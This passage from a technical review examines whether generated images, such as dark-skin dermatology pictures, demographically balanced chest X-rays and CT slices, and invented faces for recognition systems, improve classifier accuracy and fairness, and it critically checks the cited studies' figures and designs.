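Generated pictures helped even when the generator's fine-tuning data included none of these diseases on dark skin. Averaged over the three networks, 6,140 generated pictures added 4.3 points, and the 56 real photographs alone added 2.8. For two of the three networks, however, the real photographs added more than the generated pictures did.

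Using both added 11.2 points, well above the 7.1 expected from the separate gains. This is probably because the generator also learned from the 56 photographs, which improved its pictures of dark skin. The result is a strong reason to find a few real examples before generating anything, as the text version of Chameleon also suggested.

Starting from a photograph was essential. When Wang and colleagues used unmodified Stable Diffusion to generate images of the diseases from text alone, a classifier trained on them got 21.2% right on dark skin, not far above the 14% expected from guessing. Redrawing real photographs with the same model raised this to 69.6%, and the full method raised it to 79.6%. The classifier from the full method, which trained only on generated images, got just 53.6% right on light skin. These figures are rough because each skin group had only 56 test images, but a 26-point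 gap in favor of dark skin is a reason to test both groups.

### Does the disease look the same?

A disease often looks different on dark skin in more than background colour, and borrowing doesn't account for this. Stanford HAI's *AI Shows Dermatology Educational Materials Often Lack Darker Skin Tones* says that skin diseases look different across skin tones and that textbooks rarely show this. Inflammation that is red on light skin can look purple, grey or brown on dark skin. Melanoma in Black patients is more often on the palms, the soles or under the nails, and redrawing a photograph of a light-skinned person's back would never place it there.

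Burlina and colleagues raise the same concern about eyes. Their generator mainly changed pigment and did little to the vessels or the optic disc. This was enough for diabetic retinopathy, but they warn that some retinal diseases take different forms in people of different descent, and that capturing those differences may require more real data.

The results on real photographs limit this objection. Borrowed pictures raised average accuracy on dark skin in all three of Wang and colleagues' networks, so they can't be wrong in every respect. But accuracy could have fallen for one of the seven diseases even though the average rose. Adding eight real examples per disease also helped further, which fits the idea that light skin doesn't show everything about how these diseases look on dark skin.

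General-purpose image generators do badly without adaptation. Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color* reports on a 2025 experiment in which Joerg and colleagues made 4,000 pictures of skin conditions with four generators. Only 10.2% showed dark skin, and many didn't show the intended condition convincingly. A developer can deal with the shortage of dark skin by asking for it in the prompt. The inaccurate pictures are a more serious problem because they enter the training data labelled with conditions they don't convincingly show.

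These generators have probably improved since then, but an image with realistic pores and lighting can still show the wrong rash. Dermatologists with experience of dark skin need to check for this, and they should rate the images of each skin tone separately.

### A stopgap or a distraction

Researchers disagree about whether to use generated pictures at all. Wetsman's article for The Verge, *AI-produced images can't fix diversity issues in dermatology databases*, describes the work of Eman Rezk of McMaster University in Canada, who was turning pictures of disease on light skin into pictures on dark skin to train a cancer classifier. Rezk called real images "the ultimate solution" and saw generated ones as a way to manage until enough real ones exist. The project planned to keep searching for real pictures and add them as they appeared.

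Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist at Stanford, objected even to temporary use of generated images. One worry was that they may contain quirks that people can't see. If most light-skin pictures are real and most dark-skin ones are generated, a classifier may behave differently on the two groups, the kind of shortcut described earlier for CelebA. Synthetic pretraining reduces the risk, and so does generating images for every group, as Ktena and colleagues did.

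Daneshjou's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that the only way to confirm that generated pictures work is to test the classifier on real pictures of dark skin, and anyone who has those could train on them instead. If the classifier catches about 80% of cancers, a developer needs around 250 real cancers from patients with dark skin to measure that share to within five percentage points. Wang and colleagues got a clear improvement from far fewer images, 56 real photographs across seven diseases.

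A developer can't use the same photographs for both training and testing, so generated pictures may still be useful for training while the real ones go into the test set. By this argument, though, developers always need to collect some real photographs. Kadam reports that adding the Stanford photographs, 65% of which show skin of colour, to the training data of two skin classifiers nearly closed the performance gap between light and dark skin, without any generated images.

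Collecting real photographs takes time, and Fast Company Middle East notes that building a large new database of photographs of patients of colour raises ethical and privacy problems. Daneshjou also worried that an easy substitute would weaken the pressure to do this work. The experiments can't settle whether it would, because that depends on what hospitals and companies do after the classifier's scores improve. In HCPLive's *What Dermatologists Can Do to Make AI More Equitable* (2026), Daneshjou asked developers to test for unequal performance while they build a system as well as after its launch. A team that tests during development has to find real patients with dark skin early, while their photographs can still change the training data.

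## Chest scans balanced by sex, age and race

Chest scans suit experiments on coverage better than skin photographs do, because hospitals take them in huge numbers and usually record the patient's age and sex. American hospitals often record race as well. The groups still differ greatly in size. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,095 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The paper's training set has 45,102 images of White patients, 13,685 of Black patients, 5,521 of Hispanic patients and 2,452 of Asian patients.

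They used these 66,760 images to build RoentGen-v2, a version of Stable Diffusion that takes the patient's age, race and sex as part of the prompt. A prompt starts with these details and ends with the radiologist's summary of the scan, for example "70 year old Asian female. Small left pleural effusion."

### Eight patients for every report

To make a balanced dataset, the team used each summary eight times, once for every combination of two sexes and four races. A summary written about a 70-year-old white man was therefore also used to generate scans for a Black woman, an Asian man and each of the other groups, all with the same findings. In real hospital data, race and sex often help to predict disease, and a classifier can learn to use them as a shortcut. They are almost no help in the generated set, because every group has nearly the same findings.

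The generated dataset is balanced by sex and nearly balanced by race, but not by age. The team kept each generated patient's age within five years of the original patient's, so young patients are as scarce in the generated set as in the real one, and findings that are rare in young people stay rare.

### A gate that checks race

Three existing classifiers checked each generated image. The predicted sex and race had to match the prompt, and the predicted age had to be within seven years of the age in the prompt. If an image failed, the program retried the prompt up to three times and then dropped it. The 623,712 prompts yielded 565,154 images, a loss of 9.4%. The race check accounted for 9.2 percentage points of this loss, the age check for 0.2 and the sex check for none.

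Of the 58,558 discarded prompts, 58,025 were for Asian patients, which is 37% of all the prompts for that group. Each race got a quarter of the prompts, 155,928, but the finished set has only 97,903 images of Asian patients, compared with over 155,600 of each of the other three groups. Asian patients had the fewest real images and also got the fewest generated ones, although still 40 times the number of real ones.

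Moroianu and colleagues blame the small number of Asian patients in the generator's training data and the lack of direct signs of race in an X-ray. The race classifier could also be a cause. It is right about 95% of the time on real scans, but only 3.7% of the training images show Asian patients, so a classifier that never recognised one could still score 96% on data with that mix. If the race classifier does badly on Asian patients, the gate rejected good images of them.

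The images that pass may also exaggerate the features that distinguish sex and race. Before any filtering, the classifiers recognised the requested sex in 100% of RoentGen-v2's images and the requested race in 98%, compared with 97% and 95% for real scans. The generated images showed disease less clearly than real ones. A classifier looking for five common findings had an AUC of 0.81 on the generated images and 0.88 on real scans.

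The gate probably isn't the main cause of this. It discarded almost no generated scans for White, Black and Hispanic patients, and it required only the right label, not a confident one. It does remove ambiguous scans, which correspond to the 5% of real patients whose race the classifier gets wrong. It discarded a much larger share of the scans for Asian patients, and those that remained could well be exaggerated. A simple check would be to compare the race classifier's confidence on real and generated scans of the same group.

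Exaggerated demographic signals matter because diagnostic models pick them up. Neural networks can identify race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists know of no feature that would explain it. Researchers at MIT trained models to detect three conditions on X-rays from the same Boston hospital and found that models that were better at predicting demographics tended to have larger fairness gaps. RoentGen-v2's design offers some protection because using race does little to improve a classifier's predictions when every race has the same findings. That protection weakens once the classifier moves on to real scans.

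A gate like this also builds in American categories. In *Lost in Translation*, Bachina (2026) took demographic classifiers trained on three American X-ray collections and tested them on scans from Brazil, India, Japan, Spain, China and Vietnam. Bachina warns that cultural context affects how algorithms represent race, which could weaken worldwide attempts to reduce bias.

### Mixing or pretraining

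Moroianu and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier in four ways and tested it on real scans from MIMIC-CXR and from four outside collections: CheXpert and NIH in the United States, PadChest in Spain and VinDr in Vietnam. The table gives the average AUC over eight labels.

| Training | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.661 | 0.721 | 0.641 |
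| Generated only | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.753 | 0.635 |
| Real and generated, mixed | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.753 | 0.641 |
| Generated first, then real | 0.798 | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.781 | 0.683 |

Mixing raised AUC by an average of 2.7% across the five collections, and synthetic pretraining raised it by 6.5%. These are relative gains, so a 6.5% increase takes AUC from about 0.70 to 0.74. Mixing did not improve results for patients from the same hospital, and its benefit elsewhere levelled off at about 300,000 generated images. Pretraining helped everywhere, though on CheXpert it was not significantly better than mixing.

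This agrees with the results on CelebA and Waterbirds, where keeping real and generated images separate also worked better. In the mixed set, generated scans outnumbered real ones by more than eight to one, so the classifier spent most of its training fitting generated X-rays. When the classifier is pretrained on generated scans, it finishes training on real ones.

The other three classifiers also had a first stage, since they all started from a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The result therefore shows only that generated X-rays are a better starting point than everyday photographs. The team did not test the obvious alternative of pretraining on other real X-rays. They had left about 300,000 MIMIC-CXR images out of the study because the images showed another view of the chest or lacked some of the records, and many of them would have been suitable for pretraining. They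 also did not try reweighting, which did very well on the standard benchmarks.

Moroianu and colleagues also report that a pretrained classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real scans to match one trained on all 66,760. This helps a hospital that can download the generated images, but it doesn't reduce the total number of real scans required, because the generator was trained on the full set.

### Who benefited

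The team measured fairness across eight combinations of sex and race and eight of sex and age band. The table gives the fairness gap in AUC, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Groups | Test data | Real only | With synthetic pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and race | MIMIC-CXR | 0.149 (0.110–0.188) | 0.149 (0.105–0.193) |
| Sex and race | CheXpert | 0.051 (0.027–0.075) | 0.038 (0.021–0.055) |
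| Sex and age | MIMIC-CXR | 0.110 (0.084–0.137) | 0.104 (0.084–0.123) |
| Sex and age | CheXpert | 0.114 (0.096–0.133) | 0.085 (0.074–0.097) |
| Sex and age | NIH | 0.210 (0.164–0.256) | 0.168 (0.153–0.184) |
| Sex and age | PadChest | 0.295 (0.259–0.331) | 0.315 (0.287–0.342) |

The paper's average reduction of 16.0% leaves out MIMIC-CXR and counts CheXpert twice. On MIMIC-CXR, where the gap between racial groups was largest, balancing the generated patients by race did not change that gap. On PadChest, the gap between age groups grew by 6.8%. Most of the intervals overlap, but this doesn't rule out a real difference, because both classifiers were tested on the same patients.

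Some of the MIMIC-CXR race gap may be noise. Even if the classifier works equally well for every group, the best of the eight group scores will be above the worst by chance, and the difference grows when some groups are tiny. The test set has 7,584 images. If about 3.7% of them show Asian patients, as in the training data, there are only about 140 images of Asian patients of each sex.

The scores for individual groups are more encouraging. Pretraining raised AUC in every group defined by sex and age on all four collections, so the gap on PadChest widened only because the best-served group gained more than the worst-served one. When groups were defined by sex and race, all of them improved on CheXpert and seven of the eight improved on MIMIC-CXR. The exception was Asian women, one of the groups with the fewest real scans.

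Moroianu and colleagues also measured underdiagnosis, meaning how often the classifier labels a scan "no finding" when the patient has one. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank in all six comparisons, by 19.3% on average. By sex and race on MIMIC-CXR, the gap fell from 0.260 (0.213–0.307) to 0.210 (0.180–0.241). By sex and age on PadChest, it fell from 0.603 (0.580–0.626) to 0.490 (0.460–0.521), which is still large. The same classifier therefore looks less fair on PadChest by AUC but fairer by underdiagnosis. The two measures can differ because AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients within a group, while underdiagnosis also depends on where the developer sets the cutoff.

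### Was it the balance?

None of the four ways of training used a generated set with the hospital's original mix of patients, so the study can't separate the effect of equal groups from the effect of half a million extra images.

Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, give a reason to doubt that demographic balance explains the gains in fairness. They adapted Stable Diffusion to CheXpert with LoRA and made about 84,000 images, 6,000 for each disease label, but only around 10% came with demographic details. Adding the generated images to real scans raised one classifier's AUC on CheXpert from 0.818 to 0.841. As the team increased the share of generated images from 0% to 100%, the gaps between groups fell from 0.030 to 0.003 for sex, from 0.062 to 0.010 for race and from 0.058 to 0.008 for age.

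If these figures hold up, equal numbers of each group can't be the main reason for them, because Ktena and colleagues also narrowed gaps on chest X-rays with a generator that was given only the diagnosis. Equal numbers of each disease, or more varied images, would explain both results. The main fairness table by Rehman and colleagues is weaker evidence because it compares two classifiers trained with generated images with five entirely different models. One of those five has the same gap between the sexes (0.011), and another has a slightly smaller gap between age groups.

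*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains its image generator more often on rare combinations of group and disease, adds a term that rewards variety, and has doctors choose between pairs of images to steer the generator towards the right signs of disease. The paper reports a fairness improvement of 80.0% for chest X-rays, in an experiment where the only groups were men and women. The figure matches the average of four relative changes: one score rose by 138%, and three gaps shrank by 87%, 75% and 20%.

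Averaging these figures makes a modest result look dramatic. The AUC for men rose from 0.71 with plain Stable Diffusion to 0.74 with FairGen, while the AUC for women was 0.76 with plain Stable Diffusion. Plain Stable Diffusion did better than FairGen on one of the four measures, how evenly the classifier catches actual cases across groups (a gap of 0.43 against 0.49). FairGen also reweights the classifier's training, so the generated images may not account for all of the improvement. In a blinded review, experts comparing a generated X-ray with a real one chose the generated one as the better example of the disease 55% of the time.

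In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (July 2026), Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues tested the effect of balance directly. They trained classifiers to tell lungs with COVID-19 from normal ones in CT scans. They generated 40,000 slices (the cross-sections that make up a CT scan), with 2,000 for each combination of sex, age band and diagnosis, using five age bands. They also generated 58,499 slices with the same mix of patients as the real training set.

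Pretraining on the balanced slices worked better than pretraining on the larger unbalanced set, regardless of how many real slices were used for training afterward. It improved the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing, by about 0.12. This is the best evidence among these studies that the mix of images matters. But the balanced set also had equal numbers of normal and COVID-19 slices in every group, so the benefit could come from balancing the diagnosis rather than sex and age.

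### One hundredth of the data

The CT study's main claim is that its method cuts the amount of real data needed by a factor of 100. The table gives the average MCC over ten groups defined by sex and age, and the MCC of the lowest-scoring group.

| Training data | Average MCC | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Real slices, diagnoses balanced | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real mixed with 40,000 generated | 0.70 | 0.16 |
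| 40,000 real mixed with 40,000 generated | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 generated, then 585 real | 0.81–0.83 | 0.52 |

The last row shows a range because Ibrahim and colleagues give both figures. They conclude that generated slices do harm when there are few real ones, but to show this they needed to train a classifier on the 500 real slices alone, and they didn't. The mixture might have done better than that classifier. The third row is worse than the first, but the first has over 100 times as many real slices, which could explain the difference.

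The comparison between the third and fifth rows is more reliable because both classifiers used the same generated slices and almost the same number of real ones. Over five training runs, pretraining beat mixing by 0.109 on average and by 0.367 for the worst group. Mixing worked only when real slices were plentiful, and it overtook training on the full real set at around 20,000 real slices.

The "100 times" figure is based only on the 585 real slices in the last row, which are 1% of 58,499. The generator had already trained on another 62,829 real slices, each labelled with a diagnosis, sex and age band. Including those, the method used 63,414 labelled slices, 8% more than the classifier it beat.

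A hospital could still need less data of its own if it used a generator someone else had built, and Ibrahim and colleagues have published theirs. That would depend on the hospital's scans looking like the ones the generator was trained on. The study didn't test this because all its data came from one dataset.

Even the 585 slices are more data than the number suggests. Neighbouring slices of one patient look much alike, so the number of patients matters more than the number of slices. The training set has 588 patients with about 100 slices each. If the team drew 1% of the slices at random, the sample would include roughly 370 patients.

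The paper's description of the data also suggests a leak. The same 62,829 slices trained the generator and served as the test set for these experiments. Generators can reproduce images from their training data, so some classifiers may have been trained on near-copies of the test slices, labelled with the right diagnosis. This could inflate the results in every row with generated slices relative to the real-only rows. It matters less for comparing pretraining with mixing, because both had the same advantage.

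The worst-group scores need care for another reason. The classifier trained on all the real slices was right 99.6% of the time on a separate set of 16,761, yet its worst group scored only 0.17. The formula shows how this can happen. Write TP and TN for the correctly labelled COVID-19 and normal slices, and FP and FN for the two kinds of error:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

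Suppose a group has 195 COVID-19 slices and five normal ones, and the classifier gets 190 of the COVID-19 slices and one of the normal slices right. Its accuracy is 95.5%, but its MCC is only 0.16. Getting all five normal slices right would raise the MCC to 0.70. A jump in MCC from 0.17 to 0.52 in the worst group could therefore come from a few slices, perhaps all from one or two patients.

### Groups removed from the training data

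RoentGen-v2's trouble with Asian patients illustrates a general problem: the groups most in need of generated images are the least represented in a generator's training data. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of MIMIC-CXR in which the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have between 47 and 92 training images, from 26 to 48 patients. The paper's generator, CompDiff, which first appeared in March 2026, tries to generate images of such patients from what it has learned about each attribute separately.

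Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into 77 lists of numbers that guide the image. CompDiff keeps the findings in the prompt but takes the demographics out, and adds four lists for them: one each for age, sex and race, and one for the combination. During training, small extra networks have to read each attribute back from its list. In simplified form, the generator minimises

L = L_noise + L_attributes

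plus two minor terms, where L_noise is the usual error in separating noise from image and L_attributes is the error in reading the attributes back. Without that second term, the generator ignored the lists, and its patients' sex matched the request only 51% of the time.

Taking the demographics out of the prompt also made the images more realistic. In one set of trials, FID (lower is better) was 94.5 with demographics in the prompt and 70.9 without them. CompDiff reached 71.6 while controlling sex and race. Ibrahim and colleagues think that demographic words and clinical words compete for space in the prompt's representation.

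For the main test, they removed eight intersectional groups from the training data, such as Asian women aged 18–40 and Black men over 80, then used the generator to produce scans of those groups. They repeated the test with eight other groups. For comparison, they retrained RoentGen-v2 and FairDiffusion on the same data. FairDiffusion gives more weight to groups that the generator reproduces poorly.

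With embeddings from a network trained on medical images, CompDiff had the lowest average FID for all 16 missing groups. It led RoentGen-v2 by an average of 2.4 points (95% interval 1.0 to 3.7) and FairDiffusion by 1.2 points, though the second interval just included zero. With the standard embeddings, CompDiff was best in 12 groups, and neither average lead was statistically significant. FID is also unreliable for groups this small.

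The missing groups were partly familiar to the generators. When the team removed young and very old Asian patients, those aged 40 to 80 stayed in, so the generator could still learn from them. The team also used real images of the missing groups to choose which saved version of each model to test, though this helped all three generators.

Two radiologists then rated images of the 16 groups without knowing where each image came from. They scored realism from 1 to 5 and agreement with the requested findings from −2 to +2, and picked the most realistic image in each set of three.

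| Source | Realism | Agreement with findings | Picked as most realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 | 48% |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 | 37% |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 | 7% |
| Real scans | 4.92 | +0.75 | 92% |

CompDiff and FairDiffusion produced about equally realistic images. CompDiff's images matched the requested findings better, which matters more for training because the requested finding becomes the image's label. But CompDiff scored only 0.47 on this, so many of its images still don't show the findings they are labelled with. Real scans scored only 0.75, partly because a radiologist's summary often describes a change since an earlier scan, which one image can't show. The figures for real scans are based on just 12 scans.

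These results also bear on whether RoentGen-v2 exaggerates. A classifier recognised the requested race in 98.0% of the retrained RoentGen-v2's images and 94.9% of CompDiff's. Moroianu and colleagues measured about 95% on real scans, so CompDiff, which made the more realistic images, also came closer to the real rate. The difference between the two generators was not statistically significant over three training runs, so it only hints that developers should aim for the accuracy seen on real scans rather than 100%.

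Race labels need some caution. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a classifier may recognise a group from the hospital's equipment, the group's disease rate or the treatment its patients tend to receive. If the classifier assigns generated images to the intended group, the generator may be copying those circumstances.

Classifiers trained only on CompDiff's images did slightly better on real scans than those trained only on RoentGen-v2's. Their AUC was 0.011 higher on MIMIC-CXR (interval 0.007 to 0.016) and 0.009 higher on CheXpert (0.004 to 0.014). When classifiers were pretrained on generated images and then trained on real scans, those that used CompDiff's images did better in 40 of 48 combinations of settings on each collection. CompDiff had no consistent advantage when real and generated images were mixed.

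Results for the worst-served group improved more often than not. The racial group with the worst results using RoentGen-v2's images had better results using CompDiff's in 87.5% of the comparisons. But each group was defined by only one attribute, such as being Asian or being over 80. It is still untested whether a classifier improves on Asian women over 80, the kind of patient CompDiff was designed to generate.

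### Auditing a classifier on generated patients

It is hard to test a model on a small group, as well as to train it on one. A generator can supply as many synthetic patients for testing as an auditor wants, and Ibrahim and colleagues try this in both papers.

The CT study tested classifiers trained on real slices and treated their results on 71,037 real slices as the truth. It then estimated those results with a smaller real test set of 16,761 slices and with 71,037 generated slices. The generated set ranked seven groups by MCC in the correct order (a rank correlation of 1.00), while the small real set had a rank correlation of 0.61. For groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the average error in MCC was 0.081 with the generated set and 0.183 with the small real set. For larger groups, the small real set did better, with an error of 0.070 against 0.178.

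The comparison favours the generated slices, because the generator had trained on most of the reference set. To make the two real test sets, the team pooled the generator's 62,829 training slices with 24,969 others and divided the patients again. The smaller test set has only 16,761 slices, so at least 46,068 of the training slices must have gone into the reference set, making up almost two thirds of it. If the generator partly reproduces those patients, its slices will give results similar to theirs, whether or not it could do the same for new patients. The smaller test set did not have this advantage, because none of its patients were in the reference set.

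The generator also had weak control of age. A separate classifier recognised the requested sex in about 85% of the generated slices, but the requested age band in only 33% to 37%. Guessing among the five bands would give 20%. Some of the errors may come from the classifier, since age may be hard to read from a single slice. Still, the audit's groups combined sex and age, and there is little evidence that a slice labelled "over 80" looks like one from a patient over 80.

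The CompDiff paper has a cleaner design. The team reserved 28,174 real X-rays as the reference and did not use them to train or select the generators or the classifier. They retrained the generators on 31,694 other images and estimated the classifier's AUC for 27 intersectional groups. The table gives the average error.

| Test set | 9 rarest groups | 9 middle groups | 9 largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
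| Small real test set | 0.074 | – | 0.010 |
| RoentGen-v2 | 0.037 | – | – |
| FairDiffusion | 0.030 | 0.016 | – |
| CompDiff | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.038 |

For the rarest groups, all three generators gave better estimates than the real test set, which had between 6 and 47 images of each. For Asian women aged 60–80, the reference AUC, from 211 real images, was 0.783. A smaller set of 51 real images gave 0.878 (interval 0.82 to 0.93), and CompDiff gave 0.777 (interval 0.74 to 0.82). An auditor using the smaller real set would have concluded that the classifier worked much better for these women than it did.

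This is good evidence that generated patients can help with very small groups, although it comes from a single classifier. An estimate from six real images is also a weak baseline. The study doesn't include a simple alternative, adjusting a small group's estimate towards the score for all patients, which is a standard statistical method for handling noisy averages.

AUC may also be easier to estimate from generated images than the underdiagnosis rate. In a separate audit of the whole test set, the classifier's AUC on CompDiff's generated patients was within 0.010 of its AUC on real patients, averaged over eight labels, but the underdiagnosis rate was off by 9.7 percentage points. With RoentGen-v2's generated patients, it was off by 23.5 points. A rate like this depends on a fixed cutoff, so it shifts when generated images make the classifier slightly more or less confident, even if the ranking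 of patients stays the same.

The confidence interval measures only the chance variation in which patients ended up in the test set, so it doesn't reflect such errors. Generating ten times as many images makes the interval about a third as wide, but if the generator draws pneumonia in older Asian women wrongly, every additional image repeats the mistake, and the auditor gets a precise but wrong number. Only real scans of the group can reveal this, so Ibrahim and colleagues recommend checking generated audits against an independent real reference where one exists.

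## Face recognition trained on balanced generated faces

The gender classifiers that Buolamwini and Gebru tested in *Gender Shades* sort photographs into fixed categories, as do the chest X-ray classifiers above. A face recognition system has no such list. It turns each photograph into an embedding and decides whether two photographs show the same person, usually someone it never saw in training. It accepts the pair if the similarity of the two embeddings,

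cos(e₁, e₂) = e₁ · e₂ / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖),

is above a cutoff. It can make two kinds of error: a false match, where it accepts two different people, and a miss, where it rejects two photographs of one person.

To learn this, the system needs many varied photographs of each of many people. CASIA-WebFace, the usual real training set, has 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, about 47 each. A generator that replaces it has to invent people, draw each of them repeatedly in new poses and lighting, and keep them all distinct. The network learns to match different people if a person's features change between pictures, and to separate practically identical faces if two invented people look alike. Chameleon avoided these problems because its classifiers needed only one picture per person.

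*VariFace* (Yeung, Teramoto and colleagues, 2024) points out that keeping a face recognisable as the same person across images also conflicts with varying how it looks. Fifty near-copies of a portrait are consistent, but a network can't learn about side views or ageing from them.

Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data*, measured how much pictures of one person vary and how distinct different people are from each other. In the generated sets they checked, pictures of one person varied about as much as real photographs do, but each invented person resembled their closest lookalike more than people in real data do. When they combined five methods of varying a face, accuracy on a hard benchmark fell, probably because some pictures came to look like a different person.

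### The imbalance inside face generators

StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates portraits, was trained on Flickr photographs in which light-skinned faces outnumber dark-skinned ones by about 7 to 1. In *Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data* (2024), Chang, Fontaine and colleagues drew 50,000 faces from it at random. A classifier labelled 69.8% of them light-skinned and 9.4% dark-skinned, almost the same ratio.

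*Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023) likewise found that face generators roughly reproduce the diversity of their training data. Recognition systems trained on the generated faces were more biased than one trained on real faces, so the proportions copied from the training data may not be the only cause of bias.

CASIA-WebFace, which several of the generators below were trained on, is no better balanced. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) reports that it is 84.5% Caucasian, 11.3% African, 2.6% Asian and 1.6% Indian.

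### Searching for the missing combinations

Chang and colleagues leave StyleGAN2 as it is and search for the faces that random sampling rarely finds. A list of numbers θ determines each face G(θ). CLIP places the face on four scales: skin tone, masculine to feminine, hair length and age. With the prompts shortened, the skin-tone scale is

m(θ) = cos(G(θ), "light skin") − cos(G(θ), "dark skin"),

where cos compares the CLIP embeddings of the picture and the words. Cutting the four scales into steps gives a grid, in which one cell might stand for older, feminine, short-haired people with dark skin. The program tries to put a good picture in every cell. It starts from a face it has already found and makes new ones with

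θ′ = θ + |c₀| ∇f + Σ c_j ∇m_j

where *f* scores picture quality, ∇ is the direction in which a score rises fastest, and the *c* values are random. Each step therefore combines a push towards a better picture with random pushes along the four scales. The program then favours the combinations of pushes that filled empty cells or improved full ones.

| Share of 50,000 faces | Random sampling | Search |
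|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 69.8% | 56.8% |
| Medium skin | 20.8% | 18.1% |
| Dark skin | 9.4% | 25.2% |
| Older people | 37.0% | 45.7% |
| Facing the camera | 54.5% | 68.0% |

The search nearly tripled the share of dark-skinned faces, but medium-skinned faces became slightly rarer. Head position, which was not one of the scales, became less varied, a drawback for a system that has to recognise people from the side. Faces that were both dark-skinned and feminine were still scarce, so the search did not fully close the kind of intersectional gap Chameleon was built to find.

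To get several pictures per person, Chang and colleagues grouped similar faces into clusters of about two and labelled each cluster as one person. This must add some wrong labels, because two invented people who merely resemble each other count as one. The researchers then made nine versions of each face by turning the head and changing the expression.

They pretrained on the generated faces, then trained on real photographs from either CASIA-WebFace or the racially balanced BUPT-BalancedFace. They tested on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), using its African and Caucasian groups as proxies for dark and light skin. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

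| Pretraining | CASIA, dark | CASIA, light | BUPT, dark | BUPT, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.08 | 94.05 | 96.22 | 97.58 |
| Random faces | 88.69 | 94.67 | 96.17 | 97.82 |
| Searched faces | 88.94 | 94.62 | 96.32 | 97.80 |

With CASIA-WebFace, random generated faces raised accuracy on dark-skinned faces by 0.61 points, and balanced ones found by search raised it by 0.86. The 0.25-point gain from balancing is about twice its standard error. Switching to BUPT's balanced real photographs added 8.1 points. BUPT is also much larger, so balance can't explain all of that gain, but the switch helped dark-skinned faces more than light-skinned ones (3.5 points).

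Switching to AdaFace, a training loss that gives more weight to difficult examples, raised accuracy on dark skin from 79.7% to 88.1% without any generated images. Adding searched faces while keeping the older loss raised it only to 82.8%.

### How SynthFaces invents people

In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) generate the identity first, then the face. They collected about 50,000 embeddings of real faces and labelled each with race, age and sex using FairFace, an existing classifier. All the embeddings have length 1, so they lie on a high-dimensional sphere. A small network called ID-Flow learns to move a random point on that sphere to a point that could be the embedding of a real face.

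During training, the path from a random point e₀ to a real embedding e₁ follows the shortest arc between them. If ω is the angle between the two, the position at time *t* is

e_t = [sin((1 − t)ω) e₀ + sin(tω) e₁] / sin ω

and the network learns to predict the direction of travel by minimising the average of

‖v(e_t, c) − de_t/dt‖²

where *c* is the set of race, age and sex labels. To invent someone, the team picks the labels, starts from a random point and follows the predicted directions. Arc2Face, a diffusion model, then draws a face from the resulting embedding.

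To balance the dataset, they sampled the labels evenly and generated 28,000 people. Filters then removed damaged pictures, faces that did not match their labels and people who looked too much alike, leaving about 15,000. Other generators placed these people in everyday scenes, producing 150,000 captioned images, about ten per person.

The filters made the generated set less balanced. Karpukhin and colleagues measure imbalance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split, which is 0 when every category has the same share. Filtering raised the divergence for age from 0.0001 to 0.121. The finished set is still far more even than the Flickr photographs used to train StyleGAN2, with a divergence averaging 0.048 across the three labels, compared with 0.449 for the photographs.

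To check that the invented people aren't copies of real ones, the team takes each generated embedding g_i, finds the closest real training embedding r_j, and averages the distances:

ID-NonLeak = average over *i* of min_j (1 − cos(g_i, r_j)).

ID-Flow scored 0.741, while simply blending real people's embeddings scored 0.43, which means the blends stayed much closer to someone real. These scores are averages, so a few near-copies could still exist. The test also covers only the people whose embeddings trained ID-Flow, while Arc2Face was trained on WebFace42M, a far larger collection. Karpukhin and colleagues do not claim a formal privacy guarantee.

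### Equal counts, unequal variety

Most of the lookalikes the filter removed came from combinations of race and age that were rare in ID-Flow's training data. The network could produce as many people from those groups as the team asked for, but they resembled one another. After filtering, the average similarity between a person and their closest lookalike fell from 0.355 to 0.295, close to the 0.305 in the real training data. The paper calls these figures distances, but they must be similarities, because the team had already removed real pairs with a similarity above 0.4.

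Asking a general image generator for each group by name does worse than ID-Flow. Karpukhin and colleagues made 1,000 faces with Flux.2 using a generic prompt and another 1,000 using prompts that cycled through the groups. Cycling through the groups cut the label imbalance from 0.891 to 0.101, but it also made the faces more alike. The average distance from a face to its closest lookalike fell from 0.257 to 0.201, compared with 0.751 for 1,000 people from ID-Flow.

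The team says the main limit of SynthFaces is that variety within a group depends on what Arc2Face and Flux can generate, even though the labels are guaranteed to be balanced. Faces from groups that were scarce in Arc2Face's training data may be less accurate or less varied, and the filters can remove bad images but can't add variety. The team also warns that traces of the generators could make models trained on the faces work less well on real photographs.

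### Accuracy and group gaps with SynthFaces

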